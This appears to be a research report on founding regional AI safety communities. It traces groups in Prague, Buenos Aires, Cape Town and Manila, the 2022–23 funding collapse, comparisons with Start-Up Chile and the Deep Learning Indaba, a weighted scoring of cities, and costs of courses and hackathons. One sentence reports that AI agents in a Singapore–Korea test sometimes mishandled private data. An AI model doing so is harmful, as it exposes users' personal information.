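| Latest picture | Five core organisers, 2023 | Summer schools and a residential seminar, 2026 | Research fellowship, 2026 | 16 volunteers, 2026 |

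Only the Prague organisers describe leaders leaving. This probably has more to do with their candour than with bad luck, because the other accounts are short profiles, event notices and funding appeals.

**Prague.** Members of the city's LessWrong group, part of a community that formed around an online forum on reasoning, founded the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) in late 2016 with help from two people from Oxford and Harvard. Their first project was an international conference, which raised membership from about five to fifteen. According to *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism*, well-known foreign speakers attracted philanthropists and other busy people whom a student event would not have reached.

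Ordinary meetups were less successful. CZEA held slightly more than one a month, but newcomers seldom stayed unless they joined a project, and talks that suited beginners bored experienced members. Some projects failed too. CZEA offered to evaluate Czech charities, but most had no money for this and hoped to hear that their work was already effective. The organisers came to worry that trying to please these charities would bias their own judgement. The organisers also planned an AI safety workshop at a university, but the senior academics who liked the idea were too busy with their own research groups.

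At a conference in Oxford, a CZEA organiser met staff from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning. CFAR agreed to teach a workshop in Prague in October 2017 if the Czechs handled everything else, and it filled so quickly that they added a second. At least seven participants were soon working on AI safety and similar risks or moving into that work. The workshops also brought in a donor, whose grant let CZEA start paying people in 2018.

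The money came too late to keep CZEA's second chairman, Jan Kleňha, after the first had left to work for Google in Zurich. Kleňha worked about half time for much of 2017 with almost no income, and in October he took a job with the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank. CZEA called its failure to secure enough funding its biggest mistake in this period. It had also learned how much difference one committed person made, since seven volunteers with a coordinator got more done than ten volunteers who worked the same total hours.

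By the end of 2020, CZEA had run an AI summer school and helped start Effective Thesis, which steers students towards useful research topics. CZEA was still asking for donations, in a year it described as financially difficult for everyone (CZEA, 2020). It used small donations mainly to pay people developing projects that were too new to win grants.

In 2022 the Prague organisers invited people from abroad to spend the autumn there. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season* counted about 20 people working full time in or with organisations in the field, a new alignment research group and a wider community of about a hundred. It described Prague as probably comparable to or larger than any other centre in continental Europe. A reader in Berlin replied that a quick headcount there had found more than 30 full-time people, so outsiders should treat such rankings with caution. About 350 people visited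 Prague during the season, but most stayed only briefly and do not count towards the size of the local community.

The city's organisers had used a room in a teahouse as a shared office since 2016, and for the season they opened a much larger building with up to 50 desks. In 2023 Epistea, the Prague organisation that ran Fixed Point, was replacing the space's initial subsidy with membership fees and looking for long-term funding, according to its *Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point*. A desk with lunches cost 880 euros a month, with discounts for those who could not afford it. CZEA had noted a few years earlier that a philosophy professor in Prague might earn as little as $18,000 a year, so the full price was beyond many local people.

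Prague remained active in 2026. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* announced a seminar for about 35 people at a chateau in the Czech countryside, with a private donor covering the cost. The Czech effective altruism organisation advertised a summer programme at the same chateau, and the AI summer school was still running in the city. Prague has therefore kept its community through several changes of leader and office, though the city still has few full-time AI safety jobs.

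**Buenos Aires.** The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has grown quickly since 2024, mostly through courses. According to BAISH's 2026 funding page, over 80 people have taken them, and its monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them new. Six people took part in a research fellowship in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places. The group also helped some members of a 16-person Argentine delegation attend a conference in London in May 2026.

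BAISH says it was instrumental in placing five members in full-time AI safety roles and 20 in fellowships and training programmes elsewhere. The five include directors of the group, and the employers it names, such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, are based abroad. Five full-time roles in about two years is a good result for a group run by volunteers if its help made the difference in most cases, but some of these people might have found the jobs without it.

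Membership is harder to measure. The funding page lists over 250 people in a WhatsApp community, while BAISH has claimed on its website both "120+" members and more than 200 people in its chat groups. Joining a chat takes a few seconds, so course completions and attendance are better measures of size.

The 16 volunteers each have limited time. The funding page lists $60,500 in grants from four funders, but says that the money received so far covers only running costs and cannot pay salaries. The directors therefore paid a part-time operations lead and some community managers with their own donations. They asked for $27,000 to employ one and a half people for six months. One of the listed grants is for that amount, so they may now have it. Like Prague in 2017, BAISH has more activities than unpaid people can run, and losing one or two volunteers could do a lot of damage.

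**Cape Town.** AI safety work in Cape Town started with small grants to individuals. Longterm Wiki's *4 month salary for independent research and AIS field building* records a $12,000 grant to Benjamin Sturgeon in January 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future, paid him to do research and coordinate reading groups, research projects and hackathons. Leo Hyams co-founded AI Safety Cape Town and sought funding for teaching assistants on one of its courses.

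The group did technical work early on. At AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*, which fifteen people attended, members described tests they were building for the UK's AI Safety Institute to measure what AI systems could do on their own. One of the speakers, Jaco du Toit, who had a master's degree in computer science from nearby Stellenbosch University, went to a week-long AI safety camp in South Africa in November 2024. He worked on the institute's tests early in 2025 and then joined a research project with Hyams. His path shows how a small community can offer someone a next step without a move to London, but not how often this happens.

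The organisation now operates as AI Safety South Africa, with Hyams as its director. Its fiscal sponsor is Ashgro, an established body that receives donations on its behalf. In 2026 AI Safety South Africa hosted a fellowship in cooperative AI, and it ran a workshop with Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes another new institution in the same city, a laboratory at the University of Cape Town backed by Canadian and British public money. A newcomer to Cape Town may soon have several places to look for work, which would make the city more like Singapore than Buenos Aires.

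Volunteers started EA Philippines in 2018, and its members worked on several causes before the country had much AI safety activity. Manila did not host its first international conference, EAGxPhilippines, until 2023, whereas Prague's organisers had started with one. EA Philippines reported in 2025 that members were leading organisations in AI safety, animal welfare, public health and mental health, and that it would hold its first national summit that September. A community that works on several causes loses less when one becomes less popular, but it may have only a few specialists in each.

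### The boom and bust of 2022 and 2023

Money for new projects was easy to find until November 2022. In 2023, an organiser of Condor Camp, a Brazilian programme that introduced university students to risks to human survival, described that period after talking to dozens of people who ran similar projects in low- and middle-income countries. Funders would pay for experiments, and inexperienced organisers could try things in countries where hardly anyone worked on AI safety. If a project failed, donors still learned something about the country. Persuading people was harder than funding projects, because appeals on behalf of future generations competed with concern about the poverty and disease people could see around them.

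FTX's collapse ended this within days. Its grants disappeared, and other funders became slower and more cautious. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent members of the community made matters worse. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers that AI safety lacked rigour and resembled a doomsday cult. The Condor Camp organiser thought this put some people off, but had only anecdotal evidence.

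Many projects froze or closed. Organisers in poorer countries were more likely to be helping with their family's bills, and many felt they had few chances to build a career, so they could not wait months for a funding decision. Some projects received money only after their organisers had taken other jobs. A funder who resumed after a six-month pause would have found fewer projects to fund, even if nobody had lost interest in the work.

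Interest returned in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar and a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Organisers could now discuss extreme risks without a long introduction, and Condor Camp moved further towards AI safety. Funders were still more selective than before the crash. The organiser also worried that officials, who now had many people offering them advice about AI, might not give an amateurish group a second chance.

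This account is probably right about the order of events, which is easy to check. It is less reliable about the scale of those events because it does not count the projects that closed. Its author had also argued during the crisis for slowing the spread of AI safety groups. Someone who favoured rapid growth might have put more weight on the promising projects that ran out of money.

The clearest case of a community that closed is the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. In 2021 and 2022 the company gave people in effective altruism free travel, housing and a shared office there for stays of up to several months. For a short time the islands had a high concentration of people from the movement, but few had any other reason to be there, and the community ended when FTX collapsed.

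Communities can also end slowly, even after more than a decade of activity. Paralelní Polis, a centre in Prague for Bitcoin users and crypto-anarchists, had no connection to effective altruism, but it depended on a building much as a shared office does. Atlas21's *Prague* (2026) reported that it opened in 2014 and closed in 2026 because of financial difficulties and a decision by the property's owner.

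Regional projects have recovered since the crash, with different sources of money. BAISH, founded after the crash, lists grants from four funders, the largest for $27,000. Condor Camp expanded to South Africa, where du Toit attended its 2024 camp. CEA said in *Building Sustainable Momentum* that there were signs the reputation of effective altruism had stabilised, and it set a growth target of 10–15% for 2026, below the growth it achieved in 2025. Small grants from several funders spread the risk, but organisers have to write several applications and have little security beyond the next few months.

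### Start-Up Chile and the Deep Learning Indaba

Governments and researchers outside these two fields have also tried to create communities in places with few specialists. Among the best studied of these attempts is Start-Up Chile, which the Chilean government launched in 2010 to bring foreign entrepreneurs to Santiago and opened to Chileans the following year. Each team received about $40,000 without giving up a share of the company, plus desk space and, for foreigners, a one-year visa. In return, teams had to spend about six months in Chile and help local entrepreneurs, for example by giving talks.

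*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) measured what this did for the companies. Judges had scored the applicants, so the study could compare teams just above the cut-off for admission with similar teams just below it. Money and desk space alone had no detectable effect on the companies' performance. Some participants also won a place in a smaller scheme that added regular meetings with experienced advisers, who set goals and checked progress. Companies that narrowly won a place in this scheme later did significantly better than those that narrowly missed one.

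This is stronger evidence than the community histories because it includes teams that failed or never got in. It suggests that a hub founder with a limited budget should consider mentors before a larger office. However, the study covers young companies close to the cut-offs, and commercial start-ups differ from research groups. It also measures what happened to the companies rather than to Santiago. Many foreign founders left when their time was up, leaving fewer in the city than the organisers had hoped, and the government later added larger grants for companies that set up in Chile.

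The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual meeting for African machine-learning researchers. African researchers, some of them working abroad, organised the first one in Johannesburg in 2017, where about 300 people spent a week in lectures and practical sessions. The meeting has since moved around the continent, to countries including Kenya, Tunisia, Ghana, Senegal and Rwanda, and local organisers run smaller national events called IndabaX. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build translation systems and other tools for African languages, grew out of the 2019 meeting in Nairobi.

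The Indaba did not need a permanent city, because researchers could stay at their own universities and meet enough colleagues each year to start working together. This suits a continent where specialists are spread over dozens of countries, though a week a year cannot give them daily contact or a salary. The Indaba also gave newer groups an audience. In 2023 Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* took place at the South African IndabaX, so its organisers could address machine-learning researchers who had come for other reasons. No study appears to have compared people who attended the Indaba with similar people who did not, and some of its successful alumni would have done well anyway.

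### Which patterns recur

The best-supported pattern is that groups are fragile when they depend on a few organisers. It appears in Prague's history, the Condor Camp organiser's experience and the two surveys, which together reached organisers of well over a hundred groups. In the 2019 survey, organisers worried more often about a lack of successors than about being too busy to look for them. A founder can therefore learn more about a group's future by asking who would take over next month than by asking how large its mailing list is.

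Success makes the problem worse, because capable organisers attract job offers. *Changes in Community Dynamics*, by a former organiser in the rationality community, warns that the Bay Area might hire organisers faster than local groups could replace them. CEA even advertised its grants for organisers as good preparation for other work in the movement. The Prague group lost its first two chairmen to other employers. It survived, but it had about 30 members by then and several other people who could run projects, and a group of ten might well have closed.

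Paid staff seem to help, although the evidence is weaker. In the 2019 survey, 4 of the 21 groups that felt almost certain to continue had a Community Building Grant, compared with 17 of all 176 groups. Half of the full-time organisers reported at least 175 newcomers a year, while half of the part-time ones reported 25 or fewer. But only 16 organisers worked full time, and CEA may have given grants to groups that were already doing well. There is more direct evidence from Prague, where the group's chairman left after working for months with almost no income.

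Several groups also had contact with established centres. The Prague group found its most useful partner at a conference in Oxford, members of the Cape Town group worked for a British public body, and BAISH's members went on to programmes run from abroad. But people who already had such contacts may have been more likely to found a group, and groups without them are less likely to have published a history.

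Some advice is based on little more than one city's experience. Only Prague's organisers argue in detail for starting with a large conference, and Buenos Aires and Cape Town both grew without one. Prague's organisers are also the source of the claim that people stay if they work on a project together. This is plausible and fits Start-Up Chile's results with advisers, but nobody has counted how many groups ran projects and closed anyway.

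Funders can best fill this gap, because their records include projects that failed. A fund that paid for thirty regional projects in 2021 and 2022 could find out in a few weeks how many still exist, who left and where those people work now.

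## Choosing a city and a purpose for the hub

A founder should decide what the hub is for before comparing cities, because a city that suits one kind of hub can be a poor place for another. Singapore is expensive, and its working day hardly overlaps with London's, so a British charity would gain little by moving its back office there. But its government works on AI safety with both American and Chinese researchers, which few cities can offer.

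### What the hub is for

A hub that finds and trains new people needs a city with large universities and students who have no other easy way into the field. Low rents also help by making courses and stipends cheaper. São Paulo, Lagos and Manila probably all have far more capable students than existing programmes can take.

Research depends more on a few senior people who can choose good problems and supervise others, so a founder who wants a research hub should look for cities where such people already live or would agree to stay for several years.

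A hub that aims to inform a government needs to work in or near the capital, in the official language, with officials who have decisions to make about AI. A group of students in another city, however talented, would be of little help.

Some hubs mainly give organisations from elsewhere a cheaper base. They need low costs, good internet, easy visas and working hours that overlap with head office, while local talent hardly matters at first. People who already live well seldom think first of the cheapest countries. In a 2021 discussion about moving to the Bahamas, for example, one participant pointed out that Thailand had the same weather for much less money.

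A hub can also preserve capacity in case the main centres fail. To do so, it needs experienced staff and, as the hedging model showed, money that does not depend on those centres. A cheap base for London employers would not serve this purpose, because its money would still come from London.

One hub can serve several of these purposes, but the founder has to know which matters most when they point to different cities.

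### Criteria for comparing cities

In 2022 several members of the effective altruism community listed criteria for new hubs, in rough order of importance, and applied them to 21 places or groups of places. They asked where a hub would work best and which places the community had neglected.

They listed local culture first, and expected to find like-minded people in cities with a large university or many start-ups. Living conditions came second, including housing, health care, crime and the cost of living. These two criteria often conflict. In an earlier discussion, another member had noticed that effective altruism did well in some of the most expensive cities in their countries, because the things that attracted its members also attracted everyone else.

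Company and charity law ranked third because the group expected many very large projects, some of them run as companies. FTX's collapse later that year removed much of the money for such projects. A founder today is more likely to need a country where a small nonprofit can register quickly and receive grants from abroad.

Being close to government is now useful in more capitals than it was then. For AI, the list emphasised the United States and China. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have since set up AI safety institutes. In September 2026, more than twenty countries and the European Union called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, but its officials may now want advice they would have ignored in 2022.

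The group gave research institutions less weight than law or government, arguing that good researchers can create a good environment wherever they gather. This argument is more convincing for policy research than for work that needs expensive computing. A training hub also needs universities to recruit students from, whatever the quality of their research.

Immigration has changed a great deal since 2022, when the group thought that skilled workers could move between rich Western countries easily enough. AsiaOne's *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry* reports that American visas have become slower, stricter and more expensive. A consultant who helps Chinese companies settle in Singapore says that it sometimes approves a work pass within three days.

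Time zones are still a problem. The group warned that people east of about UTC+6, including those in East Asia and Australia, have trouble scheduling calls with organisations in London and California. This is a serious drawback for a hub meant as a cheaper base, but it matters much less for one that teaches students in Manila or advises officials in Tokyo.

Language is still a barrier to working with governments in countries such as Japan, France and China. Machine translation has made documents easier to read since 2022, but it helps much less in winning an official's trust in person.

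Finally, the group considered the risk of war. It named Taiwan, Eastern Europe and major Western capitals as at risk, and Latin America, Africa, Australia and Switzerland as safer. It described the community in Israel as booming but warned of severe conflict. War broke out there the following year, flights were cancelled, and many employees were called up as reservists. The risk of war matters most when choosing a site for a hub that is meant to survive if others fail.

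The list gives too little weight to people already in a city. They appear in the notes on particular places but not among the criteria. Lagos made the list although its group was inactive. Prague already had an active community, but its entry relied on a case made in a reader's comment. Groups tend to fail for lack of organisers, so five residents who will each give a day a week are a better reason to choose a city than a high ranking for quality of life.

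Civil liberties also appear only in the notes, under Singapore and the Chinese cities. They affect what staff can publish and who can safely visit. Uganda, for example, passed a law in 2023 that punishes gay sex with up to life in prison, so an international conference in Kampala would put some participants in danger. A founder should check the law for visitors as well as for residents, and ask local people how the authorities enforce it.

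### Scoring three cities

The table compares Singapore, Cape Town and Buenos Aires as places for two kinds of hub, one to inform governments about AI safety and one to find and train new people. Scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good). The scores and weights are judgements made for this example, and residents of the three cities would dispute some of them.

| Criterion | Singapore | Cape Town | Buenos Aires | Weight for informing governments | Weight for training |
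|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed people already there | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Closeness to government | 5 | 2 | 3 | 35% | 0% |
| Research institutions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15% | 10% |
| Students without other routes in | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5% | 30% |
| Low costs | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Ease of working in English | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Time zone | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Civil liberties | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 5% |

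Cape Town scores lower than Buenos Aires on closeness to government because South Africa's ministries are in Pretoria, although parliament meets in Cape Town. Buenos Aires gets full marks for its time zone because its working day overlaps with London's and California's.

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives these totals:

| City | Informing governments | Training | Both purposes equally |
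|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.95 | 2.75 | 3.35 |
| Cape Town | 2.95 | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| Buenos Aires | 3.20 | 3.35 | 3.28 |

The ranking reverses when the purpose changes. A founder who cares equally about both purposes gets three nearly identical totals, so they learn almost nothing from the exercise.

Singapore's lead as a hub for informing governments is fairly secure. It would still narrowly come first if its score for closeness to government fell to 3, the same as Buenos Aires's. Buenos Aires would overtake it only if civil liberties counted for about 35% of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion. Second place is less certain, because one more point for closeness to government would put Cape Town ahead of Buenos Aires.

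As a training hub, Singapore would still rank below Cape Town even with full marks for students who lack other routes. Cape Town's lead over Buenos Aires is less secure, because although changing any one score by a point would not reverse it, changing two could. A founder who planned to teach in Spanish could reasonably raise the Buenos Aires score for language, and if living costs there were also as low as in Cape Town, Buenos Aires would come first.

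Adding up scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which is sometimes wrong. If a hub's work includes public criticism of its host government, good universities don't make up for a law against that criticism. The founder should set a minimum score for civil liberties and drop any city that falls below it. A minimum of 3 would exclude Singapore.

A funder also wants to know what one more organisation would add to a city, which the totals don't measure. All three cities already have an AI safety group. Part of Singapore's high score comes from work that others there are already doing well, so a new organisation might achieve more in a lower-scoring capital where nobody is giving advice.

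### Singapore's place between governments

Singapore is the clearest example of a city worth choosing for its relations with other governments. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described the city as a neutral hub that advances safety through technical agreement and quiet collaboration.

Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) is the Digital Trust Centre, a research body that works with the government's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Much of its testing is in languages other than English, where AI systems' safeguards may be weaker. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a joint exercise with Japan that covered ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. In a separate exercise, more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked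 for cultural stereotypes in four AI models.

The institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a joint test with South Korea. The two institutes gave AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, 12 realistic jobs in areas such as customer service. Agents sometimes completed a job but mishandled private data. A hub in the region could contribute to such tests more easily than one in California because it can recruit people who speak the local languages.

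Singapore also brings rivals together to agree on what researchers should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting followed in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its steering committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley, Xue Lan from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zhou Bowen from the Shanghai AI Lab. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed.

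The reasoning behind these meetings is that companies and countries compete to build more capable systems but have a common interest in managing the risks, so they lose little by sharing safety research. The resulting document covers technical priorities and is not binding. There seems to be no study of whether it has changed what anyone funds or researches.

Contact with China continues between the large meetings. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, has offices in Beijing and Singapore. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a private workshop on safety testing for over 20 specialists from more than six countries. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* lists a presentation on the Shanghai AI Lab's risk management framework at a January 2026 event that IMDA supported.

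Singapore's position depends on both China and the United States tolerating it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AsiaOne that either might impose restrictions if it came to see Singapore as a back door for technology transfers. China has reportedly already banned the founders of the AI start-up Manus from travelling, after the company moved to Singapore and Meta bought it. Direct talks between the two powers could also reduce the need for a go-between. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported in September 2026 that the two countries would keep talking and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Technical exchanges may still be easier on neutral ground, especially while the two governments accuse each other of bad faith.

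Limits on speech are a drawback of working in Singapore. Under a 2019 law, ministers can order people to publish corrections to statements the government considers false, and almost any public protest needs a police permit. A 2021 law on foreign interference gives the government powers over politically active groups with foreign backers, which matters to a hub funded from California. Singapore repealed its law against sex between men later in 2022, after the list of criteria appeared, but it still does not recognise same-sex marriage.

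These limits hardly affect a researcher who tests chatbots in Malay, but they would hamper a campaigner. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, but that countries should consider a UN convention on safeguards. An organisation that wants a halt could still argue for one in Singapore, but officials might be less willing to invite it to meetings. Even an organisation with milder views may start to avoid criticising the government it hopes to advise.

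### Newcomers and residents

The Bahamas became a centre for effective altruism because people from abroad moved there together. FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) invited people already working on effective altruism projects to bring their work there. The foundation planned to take 10 to 25 people in the first round and offered each a $10,000 stipend.

FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas because the Bahamas had a licensing law for cryptocurrency exchanges, not to benefit the fellows. In *Can you say more about the motivation behind building an EA community*, Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister company, added that newcomers might become somewhat influential in such a small country. She also mentioned low taxes, beaches and easy travel to the United States, but conceded that housing was expensive and crime was high.

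A reader warned that the newcomers and the Bahamians might hardly mix, as often happens with students and residents in university towns. If the foreigners then tried to influence elections or the economy, local politicians could easily turn people against them. The reader suggested inviting Bahamian students and young professionals to events from the start and working with them on local policy. Another reader thought a movement that preached moral rigour looked hypocritical when it paid people to work in the Bahamas.

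It is unclear how much the fellows mixed with Bahamians before FTX collapsed, but the company's own staff are better documented. Chow (2024), in *Behind the scenes of how ‘effective altruism’ went to die*, describes a closed world in which colleagues lived together and made up most of each other's social lives. FTX did hire Bahamians, about 40 by January 2022, and dozens lost their jobs when it failed.

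A project run by residents survived FTX's collapse. According to *After FTX Implosion, Bahamian Tech Entrepreneurs Try to Pick Up the Pieces* (Chow, 2023), FTX was about to invest in a new programme for local technology entrepreneurs when the company collapsed. The programme went ahead with more than 30 participants because its budget had never depended on FTX's money. It served a different field, and a programme for entrepreneurs is easier to keep going than a community of foreigners in free housing. But its participants already lived in the Bahamas and did not need to leave when one company closed.

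FTX's failure would have badly damaged any hub that depended on it, so the Bahamas episode is not evidence that newcomers always fail. Newcomers also helped build the Bay Area's community, but the area already had many employers, so people could stay when a project ended. The Bahamas had few alternatives to FTX.

Newcomers can still help a community that residents have started. Organizers in Prague invited people from abroad for a season only once the city had a local community. Mexico City and Zanzibar also hosted residencies, in which people live and work in the same place for one to three months. *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar* describes one held in early 2023 for people working on Africa's most pressing problems. A residency lets a founder try out a city without signing a long lease, and shows whether visitors and residents start working together.

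A permanent move is a much larger bet. In the earlier discussion about expensive cities, one member guessed that 15 to 30 capable people moving together could attract others to a cheap and pleasant place, even if the local culture took little interest in their work. In the Bahamas, a rich donor assembled a group of that size within months. Before paying for another move like that, a funder could ask each person whether they would stay if the grants stopped.

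## Starting with a course, a reading group or a hackathon

Organizers can test a city by bringing in visitors for a residency, but a founder who already lives there can do so more cheaply by offering locals a small activity and seeing who comes back. New groups usually start by finding a few committed people. They then run a course or reading group, hold an event where people work on projects, and talk to participants individually about what to do next.

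This order matches the path organisers expect newcomers to take. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center*, a set of guides from an organisation that supports university groups, sorts opportunities by stage, from first meeting the field's ideas to taking a course, building skills, doing something like an internship and finding a full-time job. The evidence for this order is mostly by analogy. *AI Safety University Groups* recommended beginning with an introductory reading group because a similar programme had worked for about 50 effective altruism university groups.

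### Finding the first few people

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh give a candid account of their group's first year in Vancouver, which is in a core region but had no visible AI safety community. In 2024, they looked for colleagues at the University of British Columbia by asking at related events, in the effective altruism club and in online chat channels. They also asked everyone for more names. Most people had none to offer, but the two soon had a team of four. More than 50 people came to their launch event. Three offered to help, and two of them were core members by the end of the year.

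A first event can be much smaller. AI Safety Diliman, a new group in the Philippines, drew 25 people to its open *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. In Lusaka, two organisers held their first meetup in June 2026 as part of a worldwide series on AI. Joining the series brought in students, teachers and software developers who might not have come to a meeting about safety alone.

This step takes a few evenings and some food. It tests whether anyone besides the founder will do any work. Attendance doesn't show this, because many people are curious enough about AI to listen to a talk. A founder can test it by giving each volunteer a small task with a deadline, such as booking a room. If nobody does theirs, the founder will end up running the course alone.

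### Courses and reading groups

A course has a fixed list of participants and an end date, while a reading group usually takes whoever turns up. The Vancouver group tried both. Its introductory course received 58 applications in the first term, and the organisers accepted 32 people and split them into four groups. Its policy reading group averaged about five people a session, and the facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing texts and planning. Lucy and Josh recommend asking participants for a firmer commitment than their reading group did.

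MAIA, the AI alignment group at MIT, runs an eight-week course in sections of about ten people, each with two facilitators. It provides dinner and sets no homework. At a workshop for organisers of university AI safety groups, nine of the eleven voters thought participants should do the reading during the session. Many people do not read carefully at home, and the discussion suffers if half the group has not done the reading.

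A new group can run a shared course instead of building its own. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (Lili and Dennis, 2025) offered local groups one with an orientation week followed by four weeks of discussion. ENAIS, the network behind it, handled applications and scheduling and trained the facilitators. Local organisers advertised the course and looked for facilitators, which took two to ten hours a week beforehand and at most three once the course began. ENAIS could not afford to pay facilitators. In its recent rounds, 54% of participants finished, so a group that starts with 15 people can expect about eight to finish.

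A course tests whether people come back every week and whether anyone can lead a discussion, and the answer to either can be no. In Vancouver, only one participant from the first term wanted to facilitate in the second. An organiser of a summer reading group in Berkeley warned on the EA Forum that it takes a great deal of work to turn people with little commitment into very committed ones. *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, by a student organiser, reports that many people had joined because AI interested them and did not know why AI safety mattered, and it recommends spending the whole first week on that question.

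A well-attended course can also leave people's plans unchanged. At the first and last sessions of the Vancouver course, participants anonymously rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The 22 ratings from the first session and the 16 from the last differed little. If the least interested people left, the average should have risen even without anyone changing their mind, so the course probably had only a small effect on career plans. Still, about seven former participants in the group's activities were later working in AI safety, and Josh guessed that the group had influenced some of them.

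People who finish an introduction need something harder to do next. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes a technical course in Sydney and Melbourne for people who could not leave a job or family. It met every Saturday for 14 weeks, and 19 of 21 participants finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back on finishing. The course cost A$899 per participant, with free rooms and volunteer organisers. The Vancouver group used the same teaching material for four hours every Thursday evening over seven weeks, and its participants got only halfway through the opening chapter. A full day at the weekend seems to suit this material better, although the Australian participants also had twice as many weeks.

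### Project events and the Chilean hackathon

A hackathon is a short event, usually a weekend, where small teams make something and submit it to judges. It tests whether people will produce work as well as discuss it. Vancouver's attempt failed. It was a one-day event with no mentors, held in the week before final exams, and two people came.

In February 2023, students at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile held a hackathon before they had run a course, hoping to recruit people for one. They called it a "Thinkathon" to attract people who could not program. Forty people came in person and ten joined online, and teams submitted 13 proposals. More than half of the participants were about to start their first year at university. Food cost about $20 a person, and partner student organisations paid for most of the prizes, worth about $15 a person. The university could not host the event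 because of its academic calendar, so the organisers had to find two free venues within days.

Teams could choose from six problems. Two were unsolved research problems from an international prize competition, and 77% of teams first chose one of these and quickly got stuck. Two teams instead tested the honesty of language models, an easier problem, and won first and third place. Beginners seem to do better when organisers say plainly how hard each problem is.

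Twenty-six people answered a survey after the event, and 76% of them had not heard of AI safety before. They rated their current interest in working on AI safety and, from memory, their interest before the hackathon. Interest rose with an effect size of 0.54, where 0 means no change and 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.32 for interest in AI generally. The difference suggests that the event did more than make people enthusiastic about technology. But people who have just enjoyed a weekend may remember having been less interested than they were, and nearly half of the participants did not answer. Vancouver's ratings hardly changed, and they are more reliable because participants gave them at the time rather than from memory.

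The organisers lost some of the benefit because their course was not ready. Many participants were eager to apply, but applications opened late. A group that starts with a hackathon should be able to take sign-ups for its course on the last day.

### The Bogotá hub

Apart Research, which organises weekend research events in AI safety, held its Global South AI Safety Hackathon on 19–21 June 2026. Teams had 48 hours to write a four- to eight-page report on a technical or policy question. They submitted 216 reports, working remotely or at one of 17 physical hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

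*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* gives the fullest account of a single hub. Its author, a political scientist with a full-time job, had never attended a hackathon and began organising this one six weeks beforehand. He received 179 applications for about 40 places. He asked every applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and gave priority to people who already knew something about AI safety.

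He accepted about 60 people, and 33 came on the first day. Twenty-five people submitted a report, and most of them had never done AI safety research. He advises other organisers to accept about 50% more people than they have room for, but they may need a larger margin, because at Bogotá's turnout he would have needed to accept about 73 people to fill 40 places.

Several problems were avoidable. The organiser did not publish a list of participants and their ideas, so forming teams was confusing, and one of the strongest participants dropped out partly for that reason. The internet connection was unreliable. Teams were given no computing credits and paid for their own. The organiser also ordered food for 40 people through Sunday, but that was the day of a national election, and some participants arrived late or left early.

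| Item | Approximate cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Food | 1,594 |
| House for three nights | 528 |
| Furniture, equipment, power and materials | 411 |
| Travel for people from other cities | 306 |
| AI tools | 329 |
| Advertising | 177 |
| Local transport, currency conversion and other costs | 84 |
| **Total** | **about 3,430** |

This comes to about $104 for each of the 33 participants, or $310 for each of the hub's 11 reports. Apart provided all but $400 of the money.

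These figures are the cost of adding a hub to an existing event. Apart also paid centrally for the prizes, the judging and the online platform. Ethereum Hub's *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, the notice for a warm-up talk in Brazil, lists $6,000 in prizes for six teams and places in Apart's research fellowship for the best projects. Apart provided speakers too. Apart Research's *HackTalk*, for example, was a free online talk about how AI models refuse requests in languages with little training data.

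The organiser worked unpaid. Assuming he spent 150 hours (25 a week for six weeks) and his time was worth $15 an hour, his work adds $2,250, which raises the total to $5,680, or about $172 per participant. If the hub had also paid the $2,000 that its two winning teams received, the cost would have been about $233 per participant. A group planning its first hackathon should therefore try to join a larger one.

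### The two Mexican hubs

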